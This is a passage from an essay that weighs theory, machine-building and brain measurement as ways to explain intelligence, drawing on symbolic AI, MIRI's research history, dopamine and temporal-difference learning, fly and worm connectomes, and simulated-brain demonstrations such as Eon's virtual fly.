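The General Problem Solver and Cyc both belong to symbolic AI, the approach of programming explicit symbols and rules that dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. Newell and Simon, two of its founders, considered their work experimental. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), they described every new program as an experiment that "poses a question to nature". A programmer can also inspect the program to see why it behaved as it did. They wrote that a few runs and a look at the code are enough to show that a theorem prover's search grows unmanageably large, so nobody has to build and test 100 copies.

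Newell and Simon presented their main claim as a hypothesis that evidence could refute. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that stores patterns standing for things, combines them into expressions and runs processes that change those expressions. They proposed that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which shows researchers where to look without giving details. They also denied that there was any single "intelligence principle", so they didn't expect one missing idea to solve everything.

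Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered programs based on experts' knowledge, took the same view of method. In the 1960s he and his colleagues built DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, using rules the team had learned from chemists. In a 1987 paper, he and Lenat recommended putting hypotheses into programs, running the programs and learning from the surprises.

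Symbolic AI was therefore closer to the building-first view than to pure reasoning, although many of its assumptions about thought came from logic and introspection. Its record can't count against reasoning without also counting against building. A supporter of the building-first view can fairly answer that the method worked, because people discovered the limits of symbolic systems by building them, although this took decades.

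Neural networks have since behaved intelligently without anyone giving them symbols and rules, which counts against the hypothesis's claim that a symbol system is necessary for intelligence. A defender could answer that researchers may yet find something like symbols inside them. The claim that a symbol system is sufficient survives, but the networks add little support for it. They run on ordinary computers, which Newell and Simon regarded as close relatives of their symbol systems, so almost any AI program would have supported the claim.

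### Too little computing power?

Another explanation for the disappointments is that the ideas were sound but computers were too slow and data too scarce. We can check this case by case, because later researchers had much faster machines.

Chess fits the explanation well. Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, described in 1950 how a program could choose moves by looking ahead and scoring the resulting positions. The machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 used the same method with many refinements and examined up to about 200 million positions a second.

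Neural networks were also held back by a lack of computing power. They were on the Dartmouth list of topics, and Frank Rosenblatt built a simple one that learned from examples in the late 1950s. Most researchers gave up on them in the 1970s, after Marvin Minsky published a severe critique in 1969. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived interest in 2012, learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and needed about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetical operations. The IBM 704, a leading computer of the mid-1950s, could do about 12,000 additions a second, so the same training would have taken it over a million years. Better training methods mattered too, but no program could have made up for so large a shortage of computing power. The Dartmouth group was therefore wrong, at least about neural networks, to think that programming was the main obstacle.

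Slow computers don't explain Cyc's failure. Its team kept working for decades while computers became thousands of times faster, and the system still couldn't reason like a person. More computing power doesn't help much if people have to write every rule.

Someone reviewing the evidence in 1975 would probably have listed learning networks among the failures and rule-based programs among the promising ideas. By 2015 most people would have said the opposite. The idea of a learning network was essentially the same, but computers had improved. Symbolic AI also looks worse than it should because people stop calling its successes AI. Route planners, proof checkers and programs that solve equations all descend from it.

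### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000 under another name, is a better test of pure reasoning than symbolic AI, because for years it avoided experiments almost entirely. Its researchers worked on mathematical problems about idealised reasoners because they expected these problems to matter for the safety of advanced AI. For example, they asked how a machine could trust a more capable successor it had designed when it couldn't prove everything about how that successor would reason.

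Critics attacked this approach from about 2010 to 2015. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in 2012 that the institute did too little to test its ideas against the outside world. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* compared the approach unfavourably with research on asteroid impacts, in which scientists had built telescopes to find asteroids, sent probes to learn what they were made of and fired projectiles to study the damage. The piece accepted that a thought experiment can reveal confusion, but argued that it should lead to a real test and shouldn't change anyone's beliefs by itself.

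One contributor replied that nobody can experiment on a machine that doesn't exist yet. He or she also warned that people who insist on experiments may study whatever is easy to test, however unimportant, and that experiments don't show which hypotheses to test. Another contributor argued that picking a hypothesis to test already means judging it more likely than its rivals, so careful argument must be able to change beliefs at least a little. This second argument seems right, since Einstein's thought experiments gave physicists a reason to take relativity seriously, even though it took measurements to confirm it.

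The institute did produce theorems. In 2016 its researchers published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. But the theorems didn't lead to a design for a safe AI. In 2018 the institute announced that it had turned to new lines of research, which involved more programming and were mostly unpublished. In 2020 it said that these had largely failed. In January 2024 it made policy and public communication its priority, because it thought technical research was extremely unlikely to solve the problem in time. The group that worked on the mathematical foundations left later that year, when the institute's leaders no longer expected the group's results to arrive soon enough to matter.

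The critics were right that the programme would not deliver what it promised. By the institute's own account, the main problem was speed. Other people built powerful AI systems before the theory was ready, which shows that reasoning was too slow for the purpose, not that the principles the institute was looking for don't exist. The work that the institute said had largely failed was also the part that involved more programming. The institute was trying to make AI safe, not to explain how brains or minds work, so its record is little evidence of whether reasoning can explain them.

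Researchers now have capable AI systems to test, so anyone who defended pure theory in 2015 by saying there was nothing to experiment on would need a different defence today.

### Hebb's rule

The reasoning-first view has successes to cite as well. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. In its simplest mathematical form, the rule is:

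change in strength = learning rate × activity of the first neuron × activity of the second

Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons doesn't change if either is silent. Hebb used the rule to explain how experience could bind neurons into groups that stay active together and represent a thing or an idea. He had no recordings of a synapse changing, and worked from anatomy, experiments on animals and the abilities of patients who had lost parts of their brains.

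In 1973, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo found support for Hebb's idea in anaesthetised rabbits. They stimulated a bundle of fibres leading into the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with rapid bursts of electrical pulses lasting a few seconds. Afterwards, a single pulse produced a larger response than before. The effect appeared in 15 of 18 rabbits and lasted between half an hour and ten hours. This showed that a few seconds of activity can strengthen synapses for a long time, but not that both neurons have to be active. Experiments in the 1980s provided evidence that they do. Experiments in the 1990s showed that, at many synapses, the connection strengthens if the first neuron fires just before the second and weakens if it fires just after. This fits Hebb's idea that the first neuron must help cause the second to fire.

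Hebb's rule needed repairs because it has no way to weaken a connection, and a stronger connection makes joint firing more likely, which strengthens it further. If each joint firing made a synapse 10% stronger, it would be 117 times as strong after 50 firings. Hebb's larger theory had a similar flaw. In 1956 Nathaniel Rochester, another of the Dartmouth proposers, and his colleagues simulated the theory on a computer, and they had to add inhibition before the groups of neurons formed properly. Some synapses in the hippocampus also seem to follow a different rule, which can link events several seconds apart.

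Hebb gets the credit for an idea that others had already suggested. In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts briefly described a version in which a connection that can't yet excite a neuron becomes able to do so if it is active when the neuron fires. They used it only to show that a fixed network could replace a changing one.

### A ring in the fly's brain

The clearest case of theory coming first is the sense of direction. In the 1980s James Ranck discovered neurons in rats that each fire when the animal's head points in a particular direction. They keep working for a while in the dark, so the brain must update the direction from the animal's own movements. In the mid-1990s William Skaggs, Kechen Zhang and other theorists worked out a circuit that could do this.

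The neurons can be drawn as a ring, with each one standing for a direction. Each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits those further away, so activity settles into a single self-sustaining patch that marks the animal's current heading. When the animal turns, other neurons push the patch one way or the other around the ring, at a speed that matches the turn. The ring was a way to draw the connections, and the cells themselves didn't have to lie in a circle.

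In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a patch in fruit flies, in a part of the brain that happens to be ring-shaped. They held each fly's head still under a microscope while it walked on a floating ball, and used a protein that glows when neurons are active. If the ring is divided into 16 equal segments, a quarter turn by the fly moves the patch about four segments. The patch followed the fly's turns in the dark, although errors built up, and stayed in place when the fly stood still. In 2017 Jayaraman's group used light to create a second patch, and the original one disappeared, as the theory predicted. Other experiments that year found neurons that push the patch around the ring. Wiring maps of the fly's brain have since added much detail.

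This prediction was impressive because it was specific and the theorists had no fly recordings to fit. But they did have recordings from rats, and without those they would not have known that direction cells existed. Their theory was also about rats, in which the evidence for such wiring is much less direct. Several versions of the ring circuit produce the same patch of activity, so researchers needed further experiments to tell which one the fly uses.

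### Dopamine and errors of prediction

Sutton and Barto's method of learning from moment to moment, called temporal-difference learning, is the most influential of these theories. It started in the 1980s as a way to explain experiments on animal learning and to make machines learn. At each moment the learner predicts how much reward is still to come, which is called the value of its situation. When it moves on to the next moment, it calculates an error:

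error = reward + (discount × next value) − current value

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner changes its earlier prediction by a fraction of the error.

Suppose a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1 and nothing afterwards. Let the discount factor be 1 to keep the sums simple.

| What happens | Reward | Next value | Current value | Error |
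|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice comes as a surprise | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice comes as predicted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted juice doesn't come | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice but doesn't know when the light will appear, the light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. Learning therefore moves the positive error from the juice to the earliest sign of it.

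The same calculation explains how a prediction can spread backwards through a series of events. Suppose a sound comes before the light, and the learner corrects half of each error. On the first trial, the juice raises the light's value from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from the sound to the light gives an error of 0.5, which raises the sound's value to 0.25, even though the sound never comes directly before the juice.

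In the 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. These neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once a monkey learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired in response to the signal and not to the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped below its normal rate around when the juice was due. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how this pattern matched temporal-difference learning.

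The theory existed before anyone used it to explain the recordings, but some of the recordings were older than the theory, so part of the match was found in existing data. Later experiments tested the theory more directly. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues created an artificial prediction error by using light to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a signal that they would normally have ignored because another signal already predicted the reward.

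Recent experiments have challenged the simplest version of the theory. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) gave mice sugar water at random times. According to the theory, the mice's dopamine response to each drop should have stayed level or shrunk as they got used to this, but it grew. The team proposed that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward and work out what caused it. Luke Coddington and colleagues (2023) argued that in some tasks dopamine controls how fast an animal learns instead of signalling how wrong it was. Dennis Burke and colleagues found that mice learned more from each reward if the rewards were further apart. Over the same total time, the mice learned just as much overall when the team removed up to 19 of every 20 pairings of signal and reward. A simple learner that corrects itself after each trial would have learned much less.

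Supporters of temporal-difference learning have answered that it can explain many of these results if the model better represents what the animal takes to be its current situation, including how much time has passed. They may be right, but a theory is harder to refute if it can change that representation to fit each new experiment. Schultz's basic pattern has held up well, but it is still unclear whether these equations describe the rule that produces it.

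| Case | What people reasoned | Evidence they started from | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical neuron, 1943 | Networks of on-off neurons can carry out logic | Physiology of single neurons | A poor model of brains, but useful for designing computers |
| Dartmouth and the General Problem Solver, from 1955 | Good programs could capture general intelligence | People thinking aloud, and test runs | No general strategy, but the idea of guided search lasted |
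| Cyc, from 1984 | Enough hand-written facts would give common sense | Programmers' own knowledge | Tens of millions of assertions, but no human-like reasoning |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from 2000 | Mathematics could show how to make AI safe | Almost none | Theorems, but no usable design |
| Hebb's rule, 1949 | Neurons that fire together strengthen their connection | Anatomy, animals and patients | Broad support from 1973, with repairs |
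| Ring circuit, mid-1990s | A moving patch of activity can track heading | Recordings from rats | Found in flies in 2015 |
| Temporal-difference learning, 1980s | Errors of prediction drive learning | Animal learning experiments | Matched dopamine recordings, with details in dispute |

### Cases chosen with hindsight

Nobody can work out a success rate from a list like this, because its examples are remembered for how they turned out. Critics of reasoning remember Cyc because it was such an expensive failure, and admirers remember Hebb because physiologists later found something like his rule. If theorists had proposed 100 ideas about the brain and five had turned out to be right, both sides could still find true examples to support their view.

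A fairer test would take every theory published in some earlier decade and count how many survived. It would do the same for projects led by measurement, since the four-step argument includes the claim that new instruments do better than reasoning. Without that comparison, a list of failed theories can't show that theorists should have turned to better instruments. Researchers with good instruments can also miss the main point for twenty years, as they did with the frog's eye.

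Hindsight also affects what people count as the theory. Hebb's rule is a small part of a book that tried to explain thought, and the rest of the book has done less well. The 1943 theory looks like a failure in the history of neuroscience but a success in the history of computing. So how many attempts failed depends partly on which of the four goals a person has in mind.

The cases still show how reasoning worked when it succeeded. Hebb, the ring theorists, and Sutton and Barto each explained one fairly specific ability, starting from other people's experiments. Their ideas were exact enough for someone to recognise the mechanism later, or to notice where the theory was wrong. Supporters of the instruments-first view can fairly say that measurement supplied both the starting point and the test, while those who favour reasoning first can answer that the starting point was often decades-old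 evidence that anyone could have used.

None of these projects produced a complete theory of intelligence through reasoning, and in that sense they failed. But no one has obtained such a theory by measuring brains or building machines either, so its absence doesn't favour one method over another.

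## Does a complete map of a nervous system explain it?

If the four-step argument is right, wet-lab work and brain scanning will succeed where reasoning has not. Connectomes are a good test because they are the most detailed measurements anyone has made of whole nervous systems. Biologists have had the connectome of a small worm for forty years. Hospital scanners can't produce connectomes. Functional MRI, the usual way to measure activity in a living human brain, averages over blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers need a much finer instrument to see synapses, and they have to use it on a dead brain.

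### How researchers make a connectome

The usual method has five steps:

1. Researchers preserve the brain and stain it with heavy metals, which make the edges of cells visible in an electron microscope.
2. They cut it into extremely thin slices.
3. They photograph every slice through the microscope.
4. Software lines up the pictures, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses.
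5. People check the software's work and correct it, which they call proofreading.

A team cut a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (the fly's version of a spinal cord) into 7,010 slices for *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026). Each slice was 45 nanometres thick, less than a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for an earlier map of a fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

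Proofreading takes most of the human effort. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) describes two kinds of mistake that proofreaders look for. A split error breaks one neuron into separate pieces, and a merge error joins pieces of different neurons. Both make the list of connections wrong. The work has become much faster as software has improved. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), each fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human time in a 2018 project and 19 minutes in a later one.

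| Published | Map | Neurons | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The worm *C. elegans* | 302 | Over a decade, mostly tracing by hand |
| 2024 | A female fly's brain | 139,255 | 33 person-years of proofreading |
| 2025 | A cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex | About 120,000 | Mostly automatic tracing, with some proofreading |
| 2026 | A female fly's brain and nerve cord | About 160,000 | 38.6 person-years of proofreading |
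| September 2026 | A male fly's brain and nerve cord | About 166,700 | 44 person-years |

Even maps called complete have gaps. The two fly maps from 2026 lack the lamina, a layer of tissue just behind the eye. In the female's map, the team had identified the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the synapses, because software often can't attach the finest branches to the right cell. The numbers of synapses between known types of neuron agreed well with earlier maps, so the missing branches may not distort the overall pattern of connections much.

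### What people have learned from the maps

The map of the worm's nervous system was useful even before its full publication. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to draw up a short list of neurons that might make a worm back away from a touch on the head. They found out which ones mattered by killing them with a laser and watching which reflexes disappeared.

The newest fly maps have answered larger questions. Male and female flies behave very differently, and nobody could have deduced whether the difference lies in the parts of the nervous system that sense, the parts that control muscles or somewhere in between. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the sexes share most of their sensory and motor neurons, and that the differences are concentrated in regions that help the fly decide what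 to do. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain either don't exist in females or take a different form, but because these neurons make many connections, 12% of the male's neurons are wired differently.

The map of the female's brain and nerve cord bears on an old dispute about whether one central system or many local systems control behaviour. The team estimated how strongly each neuron could influence every other, using the number of synapses along the paths between them. Most of the estimated influence on motor neurons came from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, so a leg's senses mainly affect that leg. Longer connections link these local loops, and the regions for learning and navigation supervise them. This supports the idea of distributed control, although the team cautions that the estimates are "no substitute for experiments".

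In the mouse project, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched short videos, then mapped the same tissue. The map contains more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025). By comparing the map with the recordings, the researchers found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other. This is roughly what one would expect from Hebb's rule, but nobody could have checked it so thoroughly without both.

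These discoveries favour the instruments-first view, but they mostly concern where things are and what connects to what. Knowing where male and female brains differ doesn't explain how the male's circuits produce courtship.

### The price of a mouse

The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* puts a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, at about 500 times the size of the mapped cube. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and that proofreading the map would cost another $7–21 billion (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*).

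Since proofreading accounts for at least 95% of that total, it is the obvious place to save money. One approach gives each neuron a random combination of proteins that works like a barcode, so software can tell which fragments belong to the same cell. In a version for flies, each of five coloured proteins can appear in any of three parts of the cell. That makes 15 labels, each either present or absent, and 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible barcodes.

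E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops barcodes for mapping brains, expected its method to cut the cost of a whole-brain map at least 100-fold, which would reduce Wellcome's estimate to roughly $70–210 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, or about $70 million for a mouse. These are forecasts, whereas recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that price a mouse would cost $7 billion, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace.

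### What the map leaves out

A cheaper map would still omit much of what determines how a nervous system behaves:

- **Synapse strength.** The map shows how many synapses link two neurons, but not how much current each one passes or how quickly.
- **Properties of neurons.** Two neurons with the same shape may need different amounts of input to fire, because their membranes contain different ion channels (tiny gates that let charged particles through).
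- **Chemical signals.** Electron microscopes reveal little about molecules, so researchers train software to guess which chemical each synapse releases. The effect also depends on the receiving cell. Other chemicals drift between neurons that share no synapse and change how they respond. Flies have about 50 genes for one large family of these chemicals, the neuropeptides.
- **Change.** Learning alters synapses, but the map shows one animal at the moment it died.

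Some of these omissions are temporary. With expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and they can label particular molecules at the same time. But they can't tell from dead tissue how active a neuron was, so they also need recordings from living animals.

How much the details missing from the map matter depends on whether they constrain the brain's algorithms or only implement them. Two models of the fly show how much a person can understand without those details.

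### A fly brain with identical neurons

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole fly brain as simply as they could. Each of about 127,400 neurons sums its inputs, gradually forgets them, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Real neurons vary, but Shiu's team gave them all the same threshold, the same rate of forgetting and the same delays. When one neuron fires, its effect on another is:

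effect = *w* × number of synapses × (+1 if the first neuron excites, −1 if it inhibits)

The team had to fit only one number, the factor *w*, which was the same for every connection in the brain. They chose it so that strong activity in the neurons that taste sugar would make a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the map, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, or from earlier measurements.

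They then activated or silenced particular neurons in the model and compared the results with real flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. One prediction was that a little-understood type of taste neuron inhibits feeding.

This is the strongest evidence that wiring can explain behaviour. The model worked even though it ignored the details of individual neurons, which suggests that those details don't matter greatly for these circuits. However, most of the tests concerned feeding and antennal grooming, two inborn behaviours whose circuits biologists already knew well. The model's neurons are also silent until someone activates them, and it doesn't represent hunger, so it can't explain why a well-fed fly ignores sugar that a hungry one eats. The neuroscientist Mineault notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that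 wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what the circuits do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Success with a fly's reflexes is therefore only limited evidence that wiring could explain the behaviour of mice or people.

### Wiring plus a purpose

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) tried another way to fill the gaps in a map. They modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. It consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, so they could use detailed maps of a small region to build a model of about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns. They fixed which neurons connect, how many synapses they share and whether each connection excites or inhibits.

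The researchers didn't know how strong the synapses were or how quickly each type of neuron reacted. Instead of measuring these things, they assumed the circuit's function was to detect motion. They trained the model on scenes from an animated film to report how fast and in which direction each point was moving. Neurons of the same type shared the same settings, so training had to find only 734 numbers.

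The researchers never trained the model to match recordings from flies, yet its neurons behaved much like real ones. Some responded only to things getting brighter and others only to things getting darker. The model's motion-detecting cells responded most strongly to the same directions as those in real flies. Overall, its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. When the team removed the correct wiring or the correct signs, the predictions got much worse.

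Supporters of both the instruments-first and the reasoning-first views can cite this result. Nobody could have deduced the wiring, but the missing connection strengths came from an assumption about what the circuit computes, which is Marr's top level. That assumption was easy to make because biologists had studied motion vision in flies for decades. For a brain region whose job is unknown, there would be no known task to train the model on.

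### Signals that don't follow the wires

The worm should be the easiest animal to explain from its map, because it has only 302 neurons, each with a name and nearly the same position in every worm. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues tested how well the map predicts how signals spread. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded the others' responses with a microscope, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons.

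The signals often differed from what models based on the wiring predicted. Some neurons responded even though they had no direct connection to the one the researchers activated. Many of these responses disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Some of these neuropeptide signals acted in less than a second, about as fast as many signals through synapses. The table of measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the anatomical map did.

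So the worm's connectome is a poor guide to its activity, even though it is the oldest and smallest connectome. The experiment refutes the claim that a map of synapses is enough, but not the broader instruments-first view. The researchers discovered the problem by making a new kind of measurement, and the remedy may be to map the chemical signals as well.

The result also casts doubt on a promising shortcut for finding out which neurons in a fly's brain affect each other. The brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test one by one. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposal by Dean Pospisil and colleagues to test only the pairs that share synapses according to the connectome, which are about 0.01% of the total, or two million. This works only if neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on one another, but in the worm such neurons sometimes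 do affect one another directly.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Even a tiny circuit's diagram fits many different mechanisms. In the stomatogastric ganglion, Byrnes's example from crabs and lobsters, three groups of neurons produce the rhythm by repeatedly firing in turn. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated the circuit with one model neuron for each group.

They combined 150 sets of neurons, which differed in their ion channels, with 135,000 sets of synapse strengths. This produced 20.25 million versions of the circuit, all starting from the same diagram of which groups connect. About 20% of them fired in roughly the right order. A stricter comparison with the timing of the rhythm in real lobsters left 452,516 versions, about 2% of the total. Some of these had very different neurons and synapses but produced almost identical rhythms.

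Someone with only the wiring diagram couldn't tell a working version from the 80% that failed. Because 452,516 versions produced the rhythm, observing it wouldn't reveal which one was responsible. This is another example of underdetermination, here in a circuit that researchers can open and probe.

Measuring more real circuits and averaging the results can also mislead. Suppose a rhythm appears only when the strengths of two connections multiply to 16. One animal might have strengths of 2 and 8, and another 8 and 2. Both circuits work, but a circuit with their average strengths, 5 and 5, fails because the product is 25. Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues found this problem with a model neuron in 2002. Marder's laboratory later showed two- to fourfold differences in some ion channels between the same neuron in different crabs.

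The crab studies suggest that the useful explanation of the circuit is a rule about which combinations of strengths work, rather than a list of exact strengths. Researchers need measurements to find and check such a rule, but they also have to realise that they should look for one.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to copy brains into computers, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walked, stopped to groom itself and ate slices of banana, while dots representing its neurons flickered beside it. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, wrote that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly".

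About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington answered with *The digital sphinx* (2026). They put a worm's brain in control of a fly's body and made it walk. Their simulation ran in a loop:

1. In the virtual fly's body, 148 sensors reported the angles of its legs and body and how fast they were changing.
2. The simulation mixed these signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. It made no difference whether a neuron normally detects touch, smell or something else.
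3. Activity spread through the worm's 302 neurons. The strength of each connection depended on its number of synapses, and its sign on the chemical that the first neuron releases.
4. An artificial network called a decoder read the activity of the worm's motor neurons, compressed it to 16 numbers and turned those into commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs.
5. The legs moved, which changed the readings of the sensors.

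The researchers left the worm's connections unchanged and trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning to reward it when the virtual legs moved like those of real flies in recordings.

The sphinx walked very realistically, even though worms wriggle and have no legs, and flies have more motor neurons for their legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. The decoder had learned to produce walking from whatever signals it received. Brunton's team concluded that the model had no biological meaning, and that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour well without reproducing anything about its brain.

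The scientists who reviewed the paper for the journal eLife agreed with the warning but thought the experiment was incomplete. Brunton's team had written that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's brain. One reviewer pointed out that they hadn't tested this, and suggested replacing the connectome with a random network, or shuffling its connections, to see whether the walking got worse. Two other reviewers doubted that the model was meaningless. A worm's wriggling and a fly's walking are both rhythmic, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. One of these two suspected that the worm's brain would have more trouble with a task such as navigating by sight.

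That reviewer also asked how the team would have known their model was useless if they had built it from a fly's brain. Nobody would have found it absurd for a fly with a fly's brain to walk, even though the decoder alone might have produced the walking there too. The shuffled controls would provide part of the answer, because if a model walks equally well with scrambled wiring, its walking is no evidence that the wiring is right.

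### Eon's reply

A few days after the video of its virtual fly, Eon explained the design in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The fly's brain was the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. Every 15 milliseconds, the program read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain towards the body. The team had chosen by hand which action each neuron should trigger, such as turning, walking forward or grooming. Controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate flies then calculated the leg movements. The company called the activity in the fly's visual system somewhat "decorative", because it had little effect on behaviour. It also warned against taking the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

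*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the brain model did much less than viewers would assume. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into coordinated steps, and Eon's model included none of them. A three-line script could have replaced the brain model without changing the video much: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

Shiu accepted part of the sphinx criticism. In *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, published by The Transmitter, he agreed that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He added that the company had partly wanted to show that the subject was exciting and no longer science fiction. Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly circuits at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, said that without more details nobody could tell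 whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network.

The criticism applies to the video, not to Shiu's 2024 model. Nobody trained a decoder to produce the right answers for that model, and the team checked its predictions about particular neurons against real flies. Those tests could have exposed a wrong wiring diagram, whereas the video could easily have been made with one.

The same problem came up again in September 2026, when members of the public used the new map of the male fly to make simulated flies play video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The maker of a fly that played Beat Saber, a game about slicing blocks in time to music, said the fly had learned a single track and couldn't play others.

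### The Human Brain Project

The largest attempt to understand a brain by simulating it began long before anyone had these maps. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a human brain could be built in a computer within ten years. He was leading the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was simulating rat cortex in great detail. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with Markram as its leading figure. It cost about €600 million over the next ten years.

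Many neuroscientists thought the plan was premature. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow aims and management, and threatened a boycott. After an outside review, the project changed its leadership and turned towards building tools that other researchers could use. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain, but it produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a platform for sharing data and simulations, and new kinds of computer hardware.

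Blue Brain's best-known result shows why the original plan was so hard. In 2015 Markram's team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a piece of rat cortex smaller than a third of a cubic millimetre. They had no connectome of it, so they measured a sample of neurons and used rules to estimate where the rest would connect. The simulation reproduced several experimental findings, but critics asked what anyone had learned about how the cortex works.

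One reviewer of the sphinx called Blue Brain a failure and concluded that more biological detail doesn't necessarily bring more insight. That seems right, but Blue Brain is a poor test of what complete maps can do, because its simulators had to guess most of the connections. A defender of the instruments-first view can say that they started too early. Blue Brain is stronger evidence against the idea that researchers can wait until the simulation is running to decide what they want to explain. Shiu's team used far simpler model neurons, but they asked a specific question about feeding and got an answer they could check.

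### Measurements that may be impossible

Researchers can now map far more neurons than they can record in action. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded every pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Researchers have used microscopes to follow about a million neurons in a mouse, but at two pictures a second, which is too slow to capture each pulse because a pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. Electrical probes can record each pulse, but only from a few thousand neurons at a time.

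Better engineering may close this gap, but the neuroscientist Mark Humphries suspects that physics could prevent it. In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, he imagines that explaining human behaviour requires recording a large share of the brain's neurons while stimulating many others. If light were the only way to do this precisely enough, it would take a huge number of photons. Brain tissue would scatter them and blur the signals. The photons would also heat the tissue, which can make neurons fire or stop them firing, so the measurement would change the activity it was meant to record. Using lenses to reach deep regions would damage the neurons in the way.

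Humphries then names three conditions for fully understanding the brain: there must be a finite amount to know, people must be able to obtain that knowledge, and they must be able to understand it. Even if each condition has a 79% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 0.79³, or about 49%. This calculation assumes that the conditions are independent and that only complete knowledge is enough, though few scientists demand complete knowledge of anything.

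His point about light is stronger, but it assumes that recording neurons requires light and that all the neurons must be recorded at the same time. Either assumption may be false. If both hold, better instruments will not be enough to explain the human brain. Researchers would have detailed maps of dead tissue but only partial recordings from living brains, and they would need a theory of how structure produces activity to work out what they couldn't record.

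## How much has mathematics explained?

The four-step argument calls for heavy mathematics as well as new instruments. Some of the mathematics is for analysing measurements, but people also hope it will supply the theory that a wiring map lacks. Researchers have used mathematics to define intelligence, to prove limits on what any learner can do, and to explain why trained networks work.

### A formula for intelligence

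Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined each part of it precisely.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Their environments include every problem of this kind that a computer program can describe, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.

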